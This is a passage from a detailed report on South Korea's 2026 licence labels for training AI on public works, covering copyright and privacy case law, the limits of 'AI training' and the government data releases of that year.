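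**The same photograph with the AI type.** The decision makes the most difference in this case. The company may now copy the photograph, crop it, label it as a fortress and train its commercial model on it, without a fee or a credit. Before 28 January, the tourism body could not have offered training on these terms through a standard label. The company still may not put the photograph on its website to advertise the model, sell it as a wallpaper, or publish an edited version. As before, a school may show the photograph in class if it names the source, but may not alter it.

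The Type 0 label on the press release did not exist in this form before the decision. If the ministry's own staff wrote the press release, the company could already have trained on it under the 2014 free-use rule, or under a Type 1 label if the ministry had attached one, but in both cases it had to name the ministry. Under Type 0, the company may use the press release without naming the ministry. It may also translate it, shorten it, post it on its own website or sell it in a collection, none of which the AI type would cover.

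Type 1 is the most open of the older labels and Type 4 the most closed, yet the company can now train more easily on the Type 4 photograph with the AI type than on the Type 1 report without it. An institution that labelled its reports Type 1 years ago and has not updated the labels since still leaves developers with the problem of crediting the source.

### "Freely use" applies only to labelled works

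The plan covers only works that fall under Type 0 or the AI type, though some descriptions make it sound broader. Digital Today describes the aim as letting anyone, including businesses, train AI on the public works of national and local government and of public institutions, and then gives this condition. Asia IP's *South Korea issues guidance on copyright and AI training data* (2026) is more precise, saying that the new categories free "certain government-owned works".

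The body that holds a work decides whether it gets one of the new labels. The January decision did not relabel any of the 33.4 million works that already had a KOGL label, so a Type 4 photograph stayed plain Type 4 unless the body holding it changed the label.

Article 11 of the Culture ministry's 2019 guideline bars the state and local governments from applying a KOGL label to a work if national security, privacy or secrecy rules exclude it from free use, or if an outsider who owns part of the rights objects. Public institutions in the narrower sense, such as state-run companies, may leave a work unlabelled if a label would considerably disrupt their operations or if they cannot avoid charging a fee. They must then register the copyright with the Korea Copyright Commission.

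If a work has an outside co-owner, the agency needs the co-owner's consent to label it. A contractor who consented to a Type 4 label in 2020 agreed to non-commercial use of the unaltered work, and that consent can hardly cover commercial AI training. The agency would have to ask again before adding the AI type, and it may not know whom to ask if it has lost its old contracts.

The September sandbox decision had the greater immediate effect. It opened about 11 million existing works to five consortia at once, with no action by the institutions that had published them. The January decision applies to all users, but it takes effect only as the new labels are added to works. It could eventually open many more works, because the AI type can also be added to Type 2 and Type 4 works, which the sandbox left out. About 22 million of the labelled works were not part of the September release.

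If an institution removes the AI type from a work, a company that has already trained on it should be safe, provided the new labels follow the same rule as the old ones. That rule lets an earlier user continue "without changing its purpose", in the OpenStreetMap Wiki's translation. The company can probably also use the work to train the next version of its model, since the purpose is still training. Saving a dated copy of the page with the label would be sensible, because the company may have to prove what the label was.

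### The supporting measures

The ministries announced four measures to go with the labels, and Digital Today describes all of them. One is a service, one is a project, and two are still intentions.

The service is a consultation desk at the Korea Culture Information Service Agency. People and organisations that have trouble using KOGL works for AI training can ask there whether they may use a particular work. The agency already had a support centre that checked rights and advised institutions and users, so the desk looks like an extension of that work. It should help people interpret an unclear label or find the right official. But it can't give consent on behalf of a rights holder, and its answer would not bind a contractor who owns part of a report.

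The second measure, also with the agency, is a project to process public works into data that developers can immediately use for training, and to make that data openly available. Under the 2019 guideline, institutions have no duty to convert, process, summarise or excerpt their works for users, so each developer had to extract the text from the same scanned reports separately. A shared, cleaned version would avoid most of that duplicated effort, and small companies would benefit most.

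The third is credit in the evaluation of public agencies for efforts to open their works. The government promised only to review such incentives. They would be new, judging by the Culture ministry's earlier assessments of how institutions manage copyright. The handbook lists ten sample questions from these assessments, covering, for example, whether the institution has its own rules on public works, whether it has appointed the responsible officials, whether they attend training at least once a year, and whether it has registered the works it labels Type 2, 3 or 4. None of the ten is about how many works the institution has opened, or how freely, so an institution could score full marks on these ten with all its works under Type 4.

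Credit for openness would give officials a reason to choose Type 0 or the AI type, but its effect depends heavily on how the government measures openness. If the government counts labels, an institution could earn credit by applying the AI type to thousands of routine notices while keeping its valuable reports closed. Counting the pages of text released, or the material developers request and receive, would be harder to manipulate.

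The last measure is the labeling duty promised in the November roadmap. The ministries planned to add it to the Copyright Act, so, unlike the new labels, it needs parliament's approval. The duty alone would not open any work for AI training, because a plain Type 4 label would satisfy it.

### The ministers' reasons

Both ministers defended the plan, with culture minister Choi Hwi-young calling public works a key resource that can lead the AI industry. He promised further changes to the rules so that people can actively use these works in new technologies. Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister and science minister, argued that the government should open as much taxpayer-funded data as possible. He wanted ministries to cooperate so that data could flow without bottlenecks.

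Bae's argument, which also underlies the free-use rule of 2014, is a good one for Type 0 but a weaker one for the AI type. A small publisher who wants to print the fortress photograph in a guidebook has paid taxes too, but the Type 4 label still prohibits her from doing so, while a company with a commercial model may use the same photograph without a fee or a credit. The taxpayer principle does not justify treating the two differently. Choi's industrial argument does, if one accepts that AI deserves special help. The AI type also has a practical defence, which neither minister is reported to have made: officials who would never agree to Type 0 may agree to the AI type, which would still give some businesses access to photographs that none could otherwise use.

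## Legal questions the new labels do not settle

An institution can only give permission for rights it holds. Type 0 and the AI type depend on the same officials to identify those rights correctly from the same patchy copyright records. A mistake can now do more damage, because a developer may rely on the labels to copy thousands of works.

### A label applied by mistake

A wrong KOGL label has already led to a copyright case, which the Seoul Central District Court decided on 9 April 2021 (2019가단5207564). *공공기관이 보유하는 저작물의 자유이용에 관한 연구* (2023), an article in the Korea Copyright Commission's quarterly, traces the infringement to an institution's error in applying the licence. The court ruled only on whether the user had infringed the copyright, not on whether the institution was liable for its mistake. The article predicts more such mistakes and warns that people may stop trusting what institutions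 tell them.

Under Article 46 of the Copyright Act, permission to use a work comes from the holder of the economic rights. A label from anyone else does not affect those rights, even if it looks official.

Whether the user has to pay is less certain. Under Article 123, the copyright holder can demand that the user stop even if the user was not at fault, but damages under Article 125 require intent or negligence. A developer who relied on a government label can reasonably argue that it was not negligent. That argument is weaker if a photographer's name is printed in the corner of the picture. If the copyright is registered, infringers are presumed negligent under Article 125.

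The developer might then try to recover its losses from the institution. The State Compensation Act makes the state and local governments pay for damage that officials cause by unlawful and negligent acts on duty, and ordinary tort law applies to a state-run company. But the KOGL terms disclaim liability for losses, and it is unclear whether a court would apply the disclaimer to a loss that the label itself caused.

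Damages were small in one case over language data. The National Institute of Korean Language paid the company Woongjin 3.06 billion won to collect texts for its "Everybody's Corpus", a database that developers also use to train language models. Woongjin's subsidiary supplied e-books, and publishers complained in 2022 that the corpus included about 16,000 titles without permission. According to Bizhankook's *National Institute of Korean Language ‘Corpus’ Project Copyright Lawsuit*, 78 copyright holders sued the two companies and won at trial and on appeal. For each book, the court awarded 70% of the list price, times five copies, times the plaintiff's share of the rights. The sole owner of a 10,000-won e-book would get 35,000 won (about $24). The awards totaled 3.44 million won, or about 44,000 won per plaintiff.

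These amounts are small for a company that can afford to train a large model, but at 35,000 won each, 100,000 mislabelled reports would cost 3.5 billion won if every owner sued. An owner who registered the work before the infringement can instead claim statutory damages under Article 125-2 of up to 10 million won per work, or up to 50 million if the infringement was deliberate and for profit.

The more serious risk is an order to destroy the model. Article 123 lets a rights holder demand the destruction of objects made by the infringing act. A rights holder could argue that a model is such an object because the developer computed its numbers from an unlawful copy. The developer would answer that one report among millions barely changed those numbers, and that nobody can read the report in them. A court would probably order the developer to delete the stored copy and pay damages, but leave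 the model alone unless it reproduces the work. That is an inference, and the 2021 judgment offers little help because it concerned only whether a user had infringed.

### Other people's material in a public work

A label can also be right for most of a document but wrong for part of it. A ministry's report may contain a newspaper's photograph, a research firm's chart and two pages of another writer's poem, and the ministry may have had permission to print them only in that report.

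The corpus case is the best guide to whether such permission extends to AI training. The appeal court rejected Woongjin's argument that it had inherited all the necessary rights from Booktopia, an e-book company it bought in 2010. The usual contract between an author and a publisher covers publishing the work or supplying it as an e-book, and the court did not think this included copying and processing the text into a separate product. The court also rejected fair use. It accepted that the corpus served the public interest, but Woongjin was working for profit, and its contract required it to obtain permissions and spend at least 80% of the fee on clearing copyright.

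Bizhankook reports that Woongjin will not appeal to the Supreme Court, so the matter is settled between these parties. Applying the ruling to KOGL is an inference, but a strong one. If a photographer allowed a ministry to print a picture in a brochure, the ministry can't turn that into permission for AI training by adding a label to the brochure.

Public bodies have lost on this point too. The Korea Institute for Curriculum and Evaluation, which sets the national university entrance exam, used other people's writing as reading passages and later posted the papers on its website for anyone to download. Asia Business Daily reported that an association that manages writers' copyrights sued in October 2019 over postings between 2009 and 2019. The Supreme Court of Korea (2024) dismissed the institute's appeal on 11 July 2024. The exception for exams did not protect the institute because the papers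 had stayed online for years after the exams were marked, with no time limit.

These are much the same papers that Upstage's chief executive asked for in July 2025. Even if the institute labeled all of them Type 0, that would permit use of the questions its staff wrote but not the passages those questions are about.

On the same day, the Supreme Court of Korea (2024) ruled on a claim by the music copyright association against five local governments and the state water company over monuments to songs. It sent back the claims against one district and the water company, and the claim over one monument in the city of Sacheon, and dismissed the rest of the appeal. This mixed result does not give a simple rule. The copyright problem can be hard to spot in a city's own photograph of such a monument, because the city may own the picture while a songwriter owns the words in it.

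Joint ownership raises a separate problem because the outsider owns a share of the whole report, not just one picture. Article 48 requires all holders of a joint work to agree before anyone exercises the economic rights, but it also forbids them to refuse in bad faith. If the same rule applies to shares created by contract, an agency could press a contractor to accept the AI type when the contractor has no good reason to object, though wanting payment for commercial training is probably a good reason.

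Developers can treat a label as reliable for the institution's own text but doubtful for anything credited to someone else. A program can remove images and passages that have a credit line, but it cannot detect a borrowed photograph that nobody credited.

### The right to be named

Type 0 seems to assume that an institution can give up the author's moral right to be named, but whether it can do so depends on who the author is.

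Article 9 normally makes a ministry the author of its staff's reports, but a contract or staff rule can provide otherwise, and the article covers only works that the employer planned. In a dispute over software, the Supreme Court of Korea (2021) accepted that such a plan can be implied, but read this narrowly because the law normally treats the person who created a work as its author. A report that a ministry ordered and published under its own name easily qualifies, but a paper that a researcher at a national institute thought of alone and signed may not.

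If the ministry is the author, it can very probably agree to go unnamed. Article 12 requires users to give the author's name as the author has shown it unless the author has expressed a different wish, and a Type 0 label looks like such a wish. The ministry can express that wish without transferring or giving up its moral right. It would also be odd for the ministry to sue someone for following its own label, but this reading is an inference from the statute.

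A freelancer, by contrast, remains the author of a photograph and keeps the moral rights even if the ministry buys all the economic rights. The same goes for the winning pictures from a photo contest. *창작물 공모전 가이드라인*, a guideline on creative contests, states that both the economic and the moral rights in an entry start with the person who entered it. A ministry cannot waive a creator's right to be named, but it can ask for the creator's consent, and a good purchase contract would do so before anyone applies Type 0.

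A user who licenses only the economic rights in a work can still infringe its author's right to be named, as a case from professional baseball shows. A club licensed songs from the music copyright association and turned them into cheering songs, and the songwriters sued. The first court rejected all their claims, but on 21 October 2021 the Seoul High Court found that the club had infringed their right to be named, because it could have shown their names on the scoreboard, its website or its YouTube channel. *야구장 응원가와 저작권*, an article on the judgment, adds that the court found no infringement of the right to integrity or of the right to make derivative works.

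The ruling both hurts and helps AI developers. If a list on a website is enough to credit a songwriter, a developer will find it harder to claim that omitting a photographer's name was unavoidable. But the club played the songs to a stadium full of people, whereas a training copy normally stays on the developer's own machines. Article 12 concerns the name on the work, its copies and the medium of publication, and a model that never displays the photograph gives the public nothing that could carry a name. The risk from training alone therefore seems low. It is higher for a publisher who relies on the Type 0 label to print the same photograph in a book without credit.

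### Personal data

A copyright licence does not authorise the use of personal data. The Personal Information Protection Act protects the people a document describes, who usually have no copyright in it, and the institution cannot consent for them. The free-use rule of 2014 excludes works that involve an individual's privacy, but an institution may overlook a name in an appendix.

But developers do not need everyone's consent. In July 2024 the Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, published a guide to using publicly available personal data for AI. Under the guide, developers can rely on "legitimate interests" under Article 15 of the Act as a basis for training if they have a legitimate purpose, need the data for it, and have interests that clearly outweigh the rights of the people concerned. The Commission also expects safeguards, such as checking where the data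 came from, removing identifying details, filtering the model's answers and responding to people who object. It published a broader guide to generative AI in August 2025. Neither guide binds the courts, but a developer who ignored them would have a weaker defence if the Commission investigated.

A 2016 Supreme Court decision offers some support. A legal information company had sold a law professor's profile, taken largely from his university's website. The court held that the company did not need his separate consent, because this use of details he had already made public fell within what he could be taken to have agreed to.

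By that reasoning, a press release with the name and office telephone number of the official in charge should cause little trouble, because those details are there so that people can get in touch about work. A report on domestic violence that describes one family closely enough for neighbours to recognise it is more of a problem, since the family never chose to appear in public. The rules are stricter still for resident registration numbers, which every Korean citizen has. The Act allows their use only on specific legal grounds, so a developer who finds them in a scanned document should delete them, whatever label the document carries.

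Personal information is harder to remove from recordings than from text. In May 2020 the Supreme Court broadcast a hearing about a singer accused of selling paintings made by someone else. An official later muted the name of the singer's manager, a co-defendant, and posted the video on the court's website with the manager still visible. The manager sued the state and won in part. In February 2025 the Supreme Court of Korea (2025) set aside the part the state had lost and sent it back to the lower court. A public body therefore does not necessarily act unlawfully by posting a recognisable face, but this does not mean a company may train on it. *Use of Publicly Available Data for AI and Data Protection Regulations* (2025), a master's thesis at Korea University, covers facial recognition, scraping and legitimate interests. A company that uses official videos to teach a model to recognise people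 would have the weakest case under the Commission's balancing test.

### What counts as "AI training"

This question arises only for the AI type, which Asia Business Daily says permits free use "exclusively for AI training purposes". What users may do therefore depends largely on where training ends. The table covers the strictest case, in which a company uses a Type 4 work that also has the AI type.

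| What the company does | Best answer | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trains a new model on the work | Allowed | Settled: the stated purpose of the label |
| Fine-tunes an existing model on it | Allowed | Strong inference |
| Tests a model on it privately | Probably allowed | Inference |
| Looks it up to answer customers' questions | Barred | Strong inference |
| Publishes it in a data set | Probably barred | Inference |
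| Sells a service whose answers reproduce it | Barred | Strong inference |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it better at following instructions. It adjusts the model's numbers as the original training did, so the ordinary meaning of "training" covers it. The government also uses the word this way. The Ministry of Public Administration and Security's *Government Official Documents AI Learning Data Search Service* offers "AI learning data" made from press releases, speeches, policy reports and meeting plans. The data includes plain text, along with question-and-answer sets, summaries and rewritten passages for fine-tuning. Summarizing a Type 4 report would normally break the ban on modification, but the AI type would have little effect if it did not allow this kind of preparation.

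It is less clear whether permission to train a model covers testing it. A developer who asks a model 500 questions about a safety manual and marks the answers has copied the manual without changing the model, so on a strict reading this is not training. But developers test a model repeatedly while they train it, to decide when to stop and which version to keep, and it would be strange to allow the training but forbid these tests. The case for allowing tests of a finished model that someone else built is weaker. Posting the manual online as a public test is publication, and the Type 4 conditions would apply.

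Many chatbots also use retrieval. When a customer asks a question, the service searches a store of documents and gives the relevant passages to the model with the question. The model itself does not change. If a travel company's chatbot does this with a Type 4 guidebook, the company is making ordinary commercial use of it. The company would need the institution's permission or a guidebook labeled Type 0 or Type 1. With Type 1, the service could give the required credit by linking to the guidebook.

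The government drew a similar line in its February 2026 guide on fair use. Asia Business Daily's *AI News-Summary Services That Swallow Entire Articles Deemed 'Illegal'* reports that the guide treats services that take in whole news articles to summarise them as unlawful, and some data analysis as exempt. The guide emphasises whether a service replaces the original in the market. Its examples concern fair use rather than KOGL, and Digital Today notes that they are not authoritative even on fair use. Still, they suggest that officials would resist reading "AI training" to cover everything an AI service does.

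The AI type may not cover passing a prepared data set to another developer, even though the recipient would also use it for training. The old terms forbid users to pass on the licence, and a public download page cannot limit what visitors do with a Type 4 photograph. The teams in the sovereign model project seem to have been cautious about this. Their data sets, which became public in August 2026, excluded data under licensing restrictions, according to Financial News. A safer method is to publish a list of the works with links, and the program that cleans them, so that each developer collects its own copies from the source.

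Finally, a model may repeat a work it was trained on. *생성형 AI 관련 저작권 쟁점과 대응 방안* (신, 2023), a lawyer's report for the Korea Culture Information Service Agency, warns that AI outputs may infringe the rights to copy a work and to make derivative works. The AI type does not remove this risk, because an answer that reproduces two pages of a Type 4 report is a copy made for a reader rather than for training. It is unclear whether the developer or the customer who typed the question would be liable. Removing duplicate documents before training makes such copying rarer, and a filter can block answers that repeat long passages of the training text.

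The consequences of breaching a restriction are also uncertain. In October 2025 the Seoul Central District Court acquitted a person charged with copyright infringement over a free font. OpenNet (2026), the digital rights group that worked on the defence, argues that breaking only a "non-commercial" condition should not lead to a criminal investigation. It describes a business in which companies give fonts away and then demand settlements from people who miss the conditions. A developer who used an AI-type work for retrieval could make a similar argument against prosecution, but one acquittal in a font case is weak support, and the argument would not prevent a civil claim.

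### Foreign users

The labels appear to be open to foreign companies. Digital Today reports that "anyone" may train on works under Type 0 or the AI type. The official English wording of the older labels, as given by the National Institute of Korean Language, refers to "the user" and sets no condition of nationality or residence. Because this conclusion rests on the absence of a stated restriction, a foreign company with a lot at stake would be safer asking the consultation desk and keeping a record of the answer.

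A label may be more useful to a foreign company than to a Korean one. Article 24-2 is an exception in Korean copyright law, so it does not protect a company that copies an unlabelled ministry report onto servers in Virginia, where American law applies. A licence is permission from the owner, who can allow copying in any country. Unless its terms limit the territory, a Type 0 label should therefore cover copying in the United States as well as in Korea.

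A foreign developer might have the right to train on a work but be unable to download the cleaned version from AI Hub. Financial News describes the August 2026 release as available to "Anyone in South Korea", and an AI Hub application form asks for the applicant's name and date of birth as they appear on an identity document, as well as their organisation and purpose. Each application covers up to three data sets. The Open Government Data Portal, by contrast, lets people use the data it provides without an application.

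### Withdrawing a label

The 2016 notice protects people who relied on a label that was later replaced. This protection probably also covers Type 0 and the AI type, an inference based on the ministry's adding them to the same standard.

The rule is hard to apply in some cases. A company may have downloaded a photograph under the AI type but not yet started training when the label disappeared. It can argue that it had already begun to use the work, because copying is the first step of training. A company that gets the photograph afterwards from another developer's old data set has a much weaker claim, because it never relied on the label and the other developer could not pass the licence on.

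The notice does not protect a developer against an outside owner who never gave permission, and such an owner's complaint will often prompt the withdrawal. A dated copy of the web page would then help show that the developer was not negligent, which matters for damages, but the owner could still demand that the developer stop using the work.

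## From permission to usable data during 2026

Even a legally sound label gives a developer only permission to use a work. A company that is allowed to train on 100,000 ministry reports still has to find the files, extract and clean the text, describe what each file contains and check the result. Most of the government's data announcements in the rest of 2026 were about this work rather than the labels, and much of the data it opened came from outside the licence system.

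### Three kinds of "opened data"

Announcements about opening data can refer to three kinds of material, which overlap but follow different rules.

| | What it is | Example | What decides whether a developer may use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public work | A copyrightable work whose economic rights a public body holds wholly or partly | A ministry's report on housing subsidies | The free-use rule of 2014 or a KOGL label |
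| Public data | Text, images, video and other material that a public body creates or manages under the law | Traffic patterns at a city's junctions | The Act on public data, plus copyright if a file contains a protected work |
| Training data built with public money | Data that a company or institute prepares for AI in a government project | Labelled videos of people doing housework | The terms of the project and of the website that distributes the data |

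The definition of public data follows 이 (2026), *공공데이터 251건 개방한 파주시…이번엔 ‘AI 고가치 데이터’ 발굴*, a report on the city of Paju. The city offers 251 data sets on the Open Government Data Portal. It added 33 of them, including the traffic patterns, after asking residents and companies what they needed. Copyright does not protect facts such as traffic counts, so labeling them Type 0 would change nothing.

A digital copy of the housing report is both a public work and public data. If a company turns it into questions and answers in a government project, the result is also training data built with public money. But a company's own videos of housework are not public works unless a public body acquires rights in them. A large release of training data is therefore weak evidence of how many public works the government has opened.

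### What has to happen to the files

A developer first has to find the works. According to the national AI action plan, which the National AI Strategy Committee and the Science ministry issued in February 2026, Korea has about 200 data platforms. A service called One-Window is supposed to show where all the data is, but the plan lists poor standardisation, outdated entries and a lack of rules for connecting the platforms as problems. Some ministries and industries have data but no platform to put it on.

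In August the interior ministry began a trial of a rebuilt data portal. *공공데이터, 이제 AI와 대화로 찾는다* (남, 2026) reports that users can describe what they need in ordinary language, and an AI recommends suitable data. That should help someone who wants traffic figures for one city, but it is a poor substitute for the complete, machine-readable list that a developer needs to collect every report from 40 agencies.

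The next job is to convert the documents into text that a language model can learn from. Scanned reports are images, so software has to recognise each character. If it misreads one character in a thousand, a 50,000-character report will contain about 50 errors. Most would do little harm in ordinary prose, but a wrong digit in a subsidy limit gives the model a false fact. Office files avoid this problem because they already contain text, but Korean agencies have long used the domestic HWP format, which many foreign tools handle badly.

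Tables cause problems in both. Suppose a report lists a monthly subsidy of 200,000 won for a single person and 300,000 won for a couple, with the households in one column and the amounts in the next. A program that reads down the columns produces "single person, couple, 200,000 won, 300,000 won". A reader can still guess which amount goes with which household here, but not in a table of thirty rows with a few empty cells.

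The data set that the Ministry of Public Administration and Security made from government documents stores tables as HTML, the code behind web pages, which preserves the row and column of every cell. It keeps pictures in separate files and marks in the text where to find them. A model can then learn that a paragraph about flood zones refers to a particular map, which ordinary text extraction would have discarded.

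Cleaning includes removing duplicates. The same press release may appear on the websites of a ministry, its regional office and the agency it supervises, and a developer who collects all three copies triples its weight in the training data. Photographs and recordings often come with too little text. A picture called "IMG_0412" is far less useful for training than the same picture captioned as the south gate of a fortress in Suwon.

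Someone then has to check the results for errors, personal data, harmful content and material that belongs to other people.

### How many works carry the new labels

As of early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a count of works under Type 0 or the AI type, or a list of the bodies that use them. The 33.4 million works reported in January are the total for all KOGL labels, and that figure dates from when the new labels were introduced. Institutions may have relabelled anywhere from a few hundred works to several million since then.

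The action plan gave the Culture ministry until the end of March to prepare practical measures for opening copyright-cleared public works as training data and making them more useful, but it set no target for the number of works. The government had presented the plan and consulted on it in December 2025, so the ministry may have regarded the January labels as fulfilling much of the task.

A slow start would not be surprising, because each institution decides for itself and takes on no new legal risk by doing nothing. But an institution that owns the rights to all its press releases could relabel thousands of them with one change to its website, so a low number in the summer could still have become a high one by December. Without a count, it is impossible to say whether the reform has achieved its own aims.

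### Labels are still not compulsory

The government had promised to make KOGL labels compulsory in 2026, but the requirement had not become law by early December. There is no sign that anyone had introduced a bill to create it.

The National Assembly amended the Copyright Act twice in early 2026, for other purposes. The first amendment passed on 29 January, the day after the ministers adopted the plan for public works. According to Shin & Kim, it treats running a website for profit to link to pirated copies as copyright infringement, and most of it was due to take effect on 11 August. The second passed on 31 March and concerns the associations that collect royalties for creators. Asia Business Daily's *Reauthorization System Introduced and Electronic General Meetings Mandated for Copyright Trust Organizations* (2026) describes a new duty to act diligently for members, and electronic general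 meetings for the larger associations.

The January vote came too soon to include the labelling duty. To make the March vote, the Culture ministry would have had to finish the text within weeks of announcing its intention. Slow drafting therefore seems a more likely reason for the missed deadline than a defeat in parliament, though there is no direct evidence of the reason.

The practical loss for developers is that no statute forces an agency to go back through its unlabelled reports and decide who owns them.

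### The AI Hub release of 27 August

The largest release of the year came on 27 August, when the Science ministry put 29 publicly funded training data sets on AI Hub. They came from the five teams in the ministry's sovereign model project and contain about 35.44 million items, or an estimated 1.56 trillion tokens. In theory, that is enough to train a model with 70 to 80 billion parameters. The teams had obtained the data with 15 billion won (about $10 million) from the project's 2025 budget for building and processing data, as 김 (2026) reports in *'독파모' 학습데이터 29종 푼다…1.56조 토큰 'AI허브' 개방*.

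| Team | Main contents |
| --- | --- |
| Naver Cloud | 2.34 million public videos, 520,000 broadcast videos, 15.5 million texts based on video clips, 12 million spoken questions and answers |
| Upstage | About 1 trillion tokens for training a model from scratch, 500,000 items for later training |
| SK Telecom | Hard reasoning problems in mathematics, science and law; speech and images; about 10,000 items for safety testing |
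| NC AI | Seven sets based on material such as manufacturing documents and recordings of calls to public complaint lines |
| LG AI Research | More than 170,000 video clips of over 50 kinds of housework, filmed in 50 real Korean homes |

Naver Cloud supplied about 86% of the items in this collection, but Upstage's data for training from scratch make up about 64% of the tokens. An item in Naver's collection may be one sentence describing a scene. LG's clips are less than 1% of the items, but their labels mark objects, object outlines and people's postures. Those labels would be valuable to a company that builds household robots and nearly useless to one that builds a legal chatbot.

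SK Telecom's safety items are "red-teaming" data, which developers use to test whether a model gives harmful answers. The team based them on Korean law and values widely shared in Korean society. A translated American set would miss some questions that matter in Korea, so this small set may be harder to replace than millions of video captions.

After the project's first evaluation, the teams gave everything they had obtained with the data budget to the National Information Society Agency (NIA), which runs AI Hub, and the Telecommunications Technology Association, according to 최 (2026), in *과기정통부, '독파모' 학습 데이터 29종 개방⋯1.56조 토큰 규모*. Before release, the two bodies checked the data's quality, looked for personal data and harmful content, and removed material whose licences restricted its release.

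The project's terms required each team to open at least half of the data it obtained with this money. Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom and NC AI opened everything that passed the checks. LG AI Research opened a statistically selected part large enough to meet the requirement. The amount the checkers removed doesn't seem to be public, so the 1.56 trillion tokens can't be compared with what the five teams had.

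The removal may also have affected the public works that the regulatory sandbox had opened to these same five teams in September 2025. For everyone else, those works would still have carried their old conditions in August, unless the institutions holding them had since chosen new labels. The checkers could reasonably have treated any in the teams' data as licence-restricted and removed them. None of the descriptions of the 29 sets mentions the sandbox works, so the public release may not have included them.

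Beyond these checks, the law firm Shin & Kim's *「독자 AI 파운데이션 모델」 프로젝트로 확보한 AI 학습용 데이터 29종 본격 개방* (2026) advises users to read both AI Hub's general terms and the conditions of each data set before using it, even when the data are free. The points to check include commercial use, redistribution and secondary uses. Most of the collection is free to download, but some sets are available only in a "safe zone", a secure online workspace that requires a separate application.

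The August release added a large volume of data to AI Hub, but few data sets compared with the 945 from government projects that the site already offered at the end of 2025. The ministry plans to open data from the project's second evaluation in the same way.

### The culture ministry's five data sets

A week later, on 3 September, the Culture ministry announced a project much closer to the original aim of opening the state's own material. Four institutions were to prepare five data sets and publish them on the Open Government Data Portal in December. They belong to the interior ministry's programme to open 100 high-value public data sets, which was part of the November 2025 roadmap. 이 (2026), in *문체부, 국악·관광 등 AI 데이터 5종 개방*, describes what each institution has to do:

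- The National Gugak Center, which preserves traditional Korean music, adds genre, instrument, rhythmic pattern and playing technique to its recordings and images.
- The National Library of Korea, Sejong, turns policy documents into questions and answers and groups information by current issue.
- The Korea Tourism Organization updates its tourist information in Korean and other languages and opens more videos, sorted by region and theme.
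- The Korea Culture Information Service Agency prepares three-dimensional models of cultural objects, along with traditional clothing and patterns.

Describing works can take more effort than permitting their use, as the music shows. A recording of a drum and a flute does not include the name of the rhythm. Few AI companies employ anyone who could identify it, but the Gugak Center does. The Culture Information Service Agency also asks experts to check its cultural and historical details. It records how objects are related, so an entry for a crane pattern might point to the official's robe it appeared on. A model trained only on pictures might learn to draw the crane without learning which robe it belongs on.

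The library collects policy documents from Korean and foreign governments, research institutes and international organisations, but owning a copy of a document does not give the library the copyright in it. The plan limits the question-and-answer set to documents that the library can open. If the library selects cautiously, it would probably favour Korean ministries' own reports over foreign material, because the rights are easier to establish.

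The ministry also wants to publish connection details for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets AI models use outside data and tools. A travel assistant could then look up a festival's opening hours while answering a question, instead of relying on what it learned in training months earlier. This may be the more useful way to supply tourist information, which goes out of date quickly. But the AI type would probably not cover this use, because it is retrieval rather than training.

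The announcement describes the five sets as public data but does not give KOGL labels for the recordings, videos and images in them, many of which are presumably public works too. Developers should check each set for a label when it is released, especially before using the files for anything besides training.

Five sets is a modest number for a ministry that oversees so many museums, libraries and archives. Financial News' *Unleashing AI on Everything from Traditional Music to Tourism* (2026) reports that seven more will follow in 2027, bringing the total to twelve. The ministry also intends to open data on books, museum objects and films later. The need for experts to listen to recordings and correct descriptions by hand would help explain the slow pace. At this rate, most of the ministry's collections will remain unprocessed for years.

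### Broadcast footage for research only

Korean television would be at least as useful to a video model as tourist films, but its rights are much harder to clear. On 5 August the broadcasting regulator and the Korea Radio Promotion Association opened about 1.17 million items of training data made from broadcasts. The ten types of data include backgrounds, people, objects, lettering and subtitles. Users may work with the data only for education and research, and only in AI Hub's safe zone once their application is approved. Access is free, 박 (2026) reports in *방송영상 AI 학습 데이터 117만 건, 국민에 개방*.

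Developers had wanted such footage for some time, but copyright, the likeness rights of the people on screen and "neighbouring rights" had been obstacles. Neighbouring rights protect performers, record producers and broadcasters separately from a work's author. A single drama scene can therefore involve the rights of a scriptwriter, two actors, a songwriter, a record producer and a broadcaster. Paying for the labelling would not have given a state-funded body all of these rights.

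These terms are much narrower than those of the AI type, which lets a company train a commercial model on its own computers. A researcher can use the broadcast data to test a method for reading subtitles, but a company that wants to sell the resulting product needs other footage or further permission. Jung Jinwoo's July 2025 request for original broadcast footage has been only partly met, through the kind of closed zone he had called unsuitable for training large models.

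Naver Cloud's 520,000 broadcast videos in the AI Hub release are a separate collection. They passed a check for licence restrictions, so they may be available on wider terms, depending on the data set's conditions.

The government is expanding controlled access as well as open downloads. On 30 September NIA reopened a data centre in Gyeonggi province, near Seoul, for work on material that may not leave a secure area. It now has five analysis rooms instead of one. *AI 학습데이터 부족 문제 풀까…NIA, 민감정보 안전 활용센터 열었다* (장, 2026) reports a plan to connect 14 regional safe zones through the cloud, so that users would not have to travel to a particular site. The centre also helps users combine data sets after replacing people's names with codes.

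This approach makes sense for hospital records and companies' internal data, which no copyright label could make available. It would be a poor way to supply ordinary ministry reports, because anyone can already read them online. Keeping the training copy in a secure room would protect nobody and mainly inconvenience small developers.

### The amendments of October 2026

The AI Hub release depended on a condition in one project's terms. On 13 October the Cabinet approved amendments that will make a similar duty general. They change the AI Basic Act, Korea's general law on AI, and the framework act on the data industry (연, 2026, *'AI 데이터의 확보·제공 확대' AI기본법·데이터산업법 개정안 통과*). The amendments will take effect in April 2027, six months after promulgation, which implies that the National Assembly had already passed them.

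Under the amended AI Basic Act, those who build or produce training data in a government project must supply it to AI Hub. They may withhold data if they judge that one of the grounds in a presidential decree applies. 김's October report lists four such grounds: trade secrets, personal data, copyright infringement and national security. The science minister and other ministers may give administrative, financial and technical support, and the law provides for quality control of the data.

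From April 2027, for example, a company that receives public money to turn 10,000 ministry reports into questions and answers would have to send the result to AI Hub. If outside contractors own half the rights in 3,000 of the reports and never agreed to this use, the company may withhold the questions and answers based on those reports. It may also try to withhold the rest by arguing that its method of writing the questions is a trade secret. If officials accepted that argument easily, it could defeat the purpose of the law.

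The strength of the duty therefore depends largely on the decree, which the Science ministry still has to draft. Data holders decide first whether an exception applies, and they have an interest in keeping useful data from competitors. The decree could require them to give written reasons for a refusal, or to supply the rest of the data when only part of it raises a problem. It could also let NIA review refusals. Without any such provision, the duty may be weaker than the sovereign model project's rule, which set a minimum of 50%.

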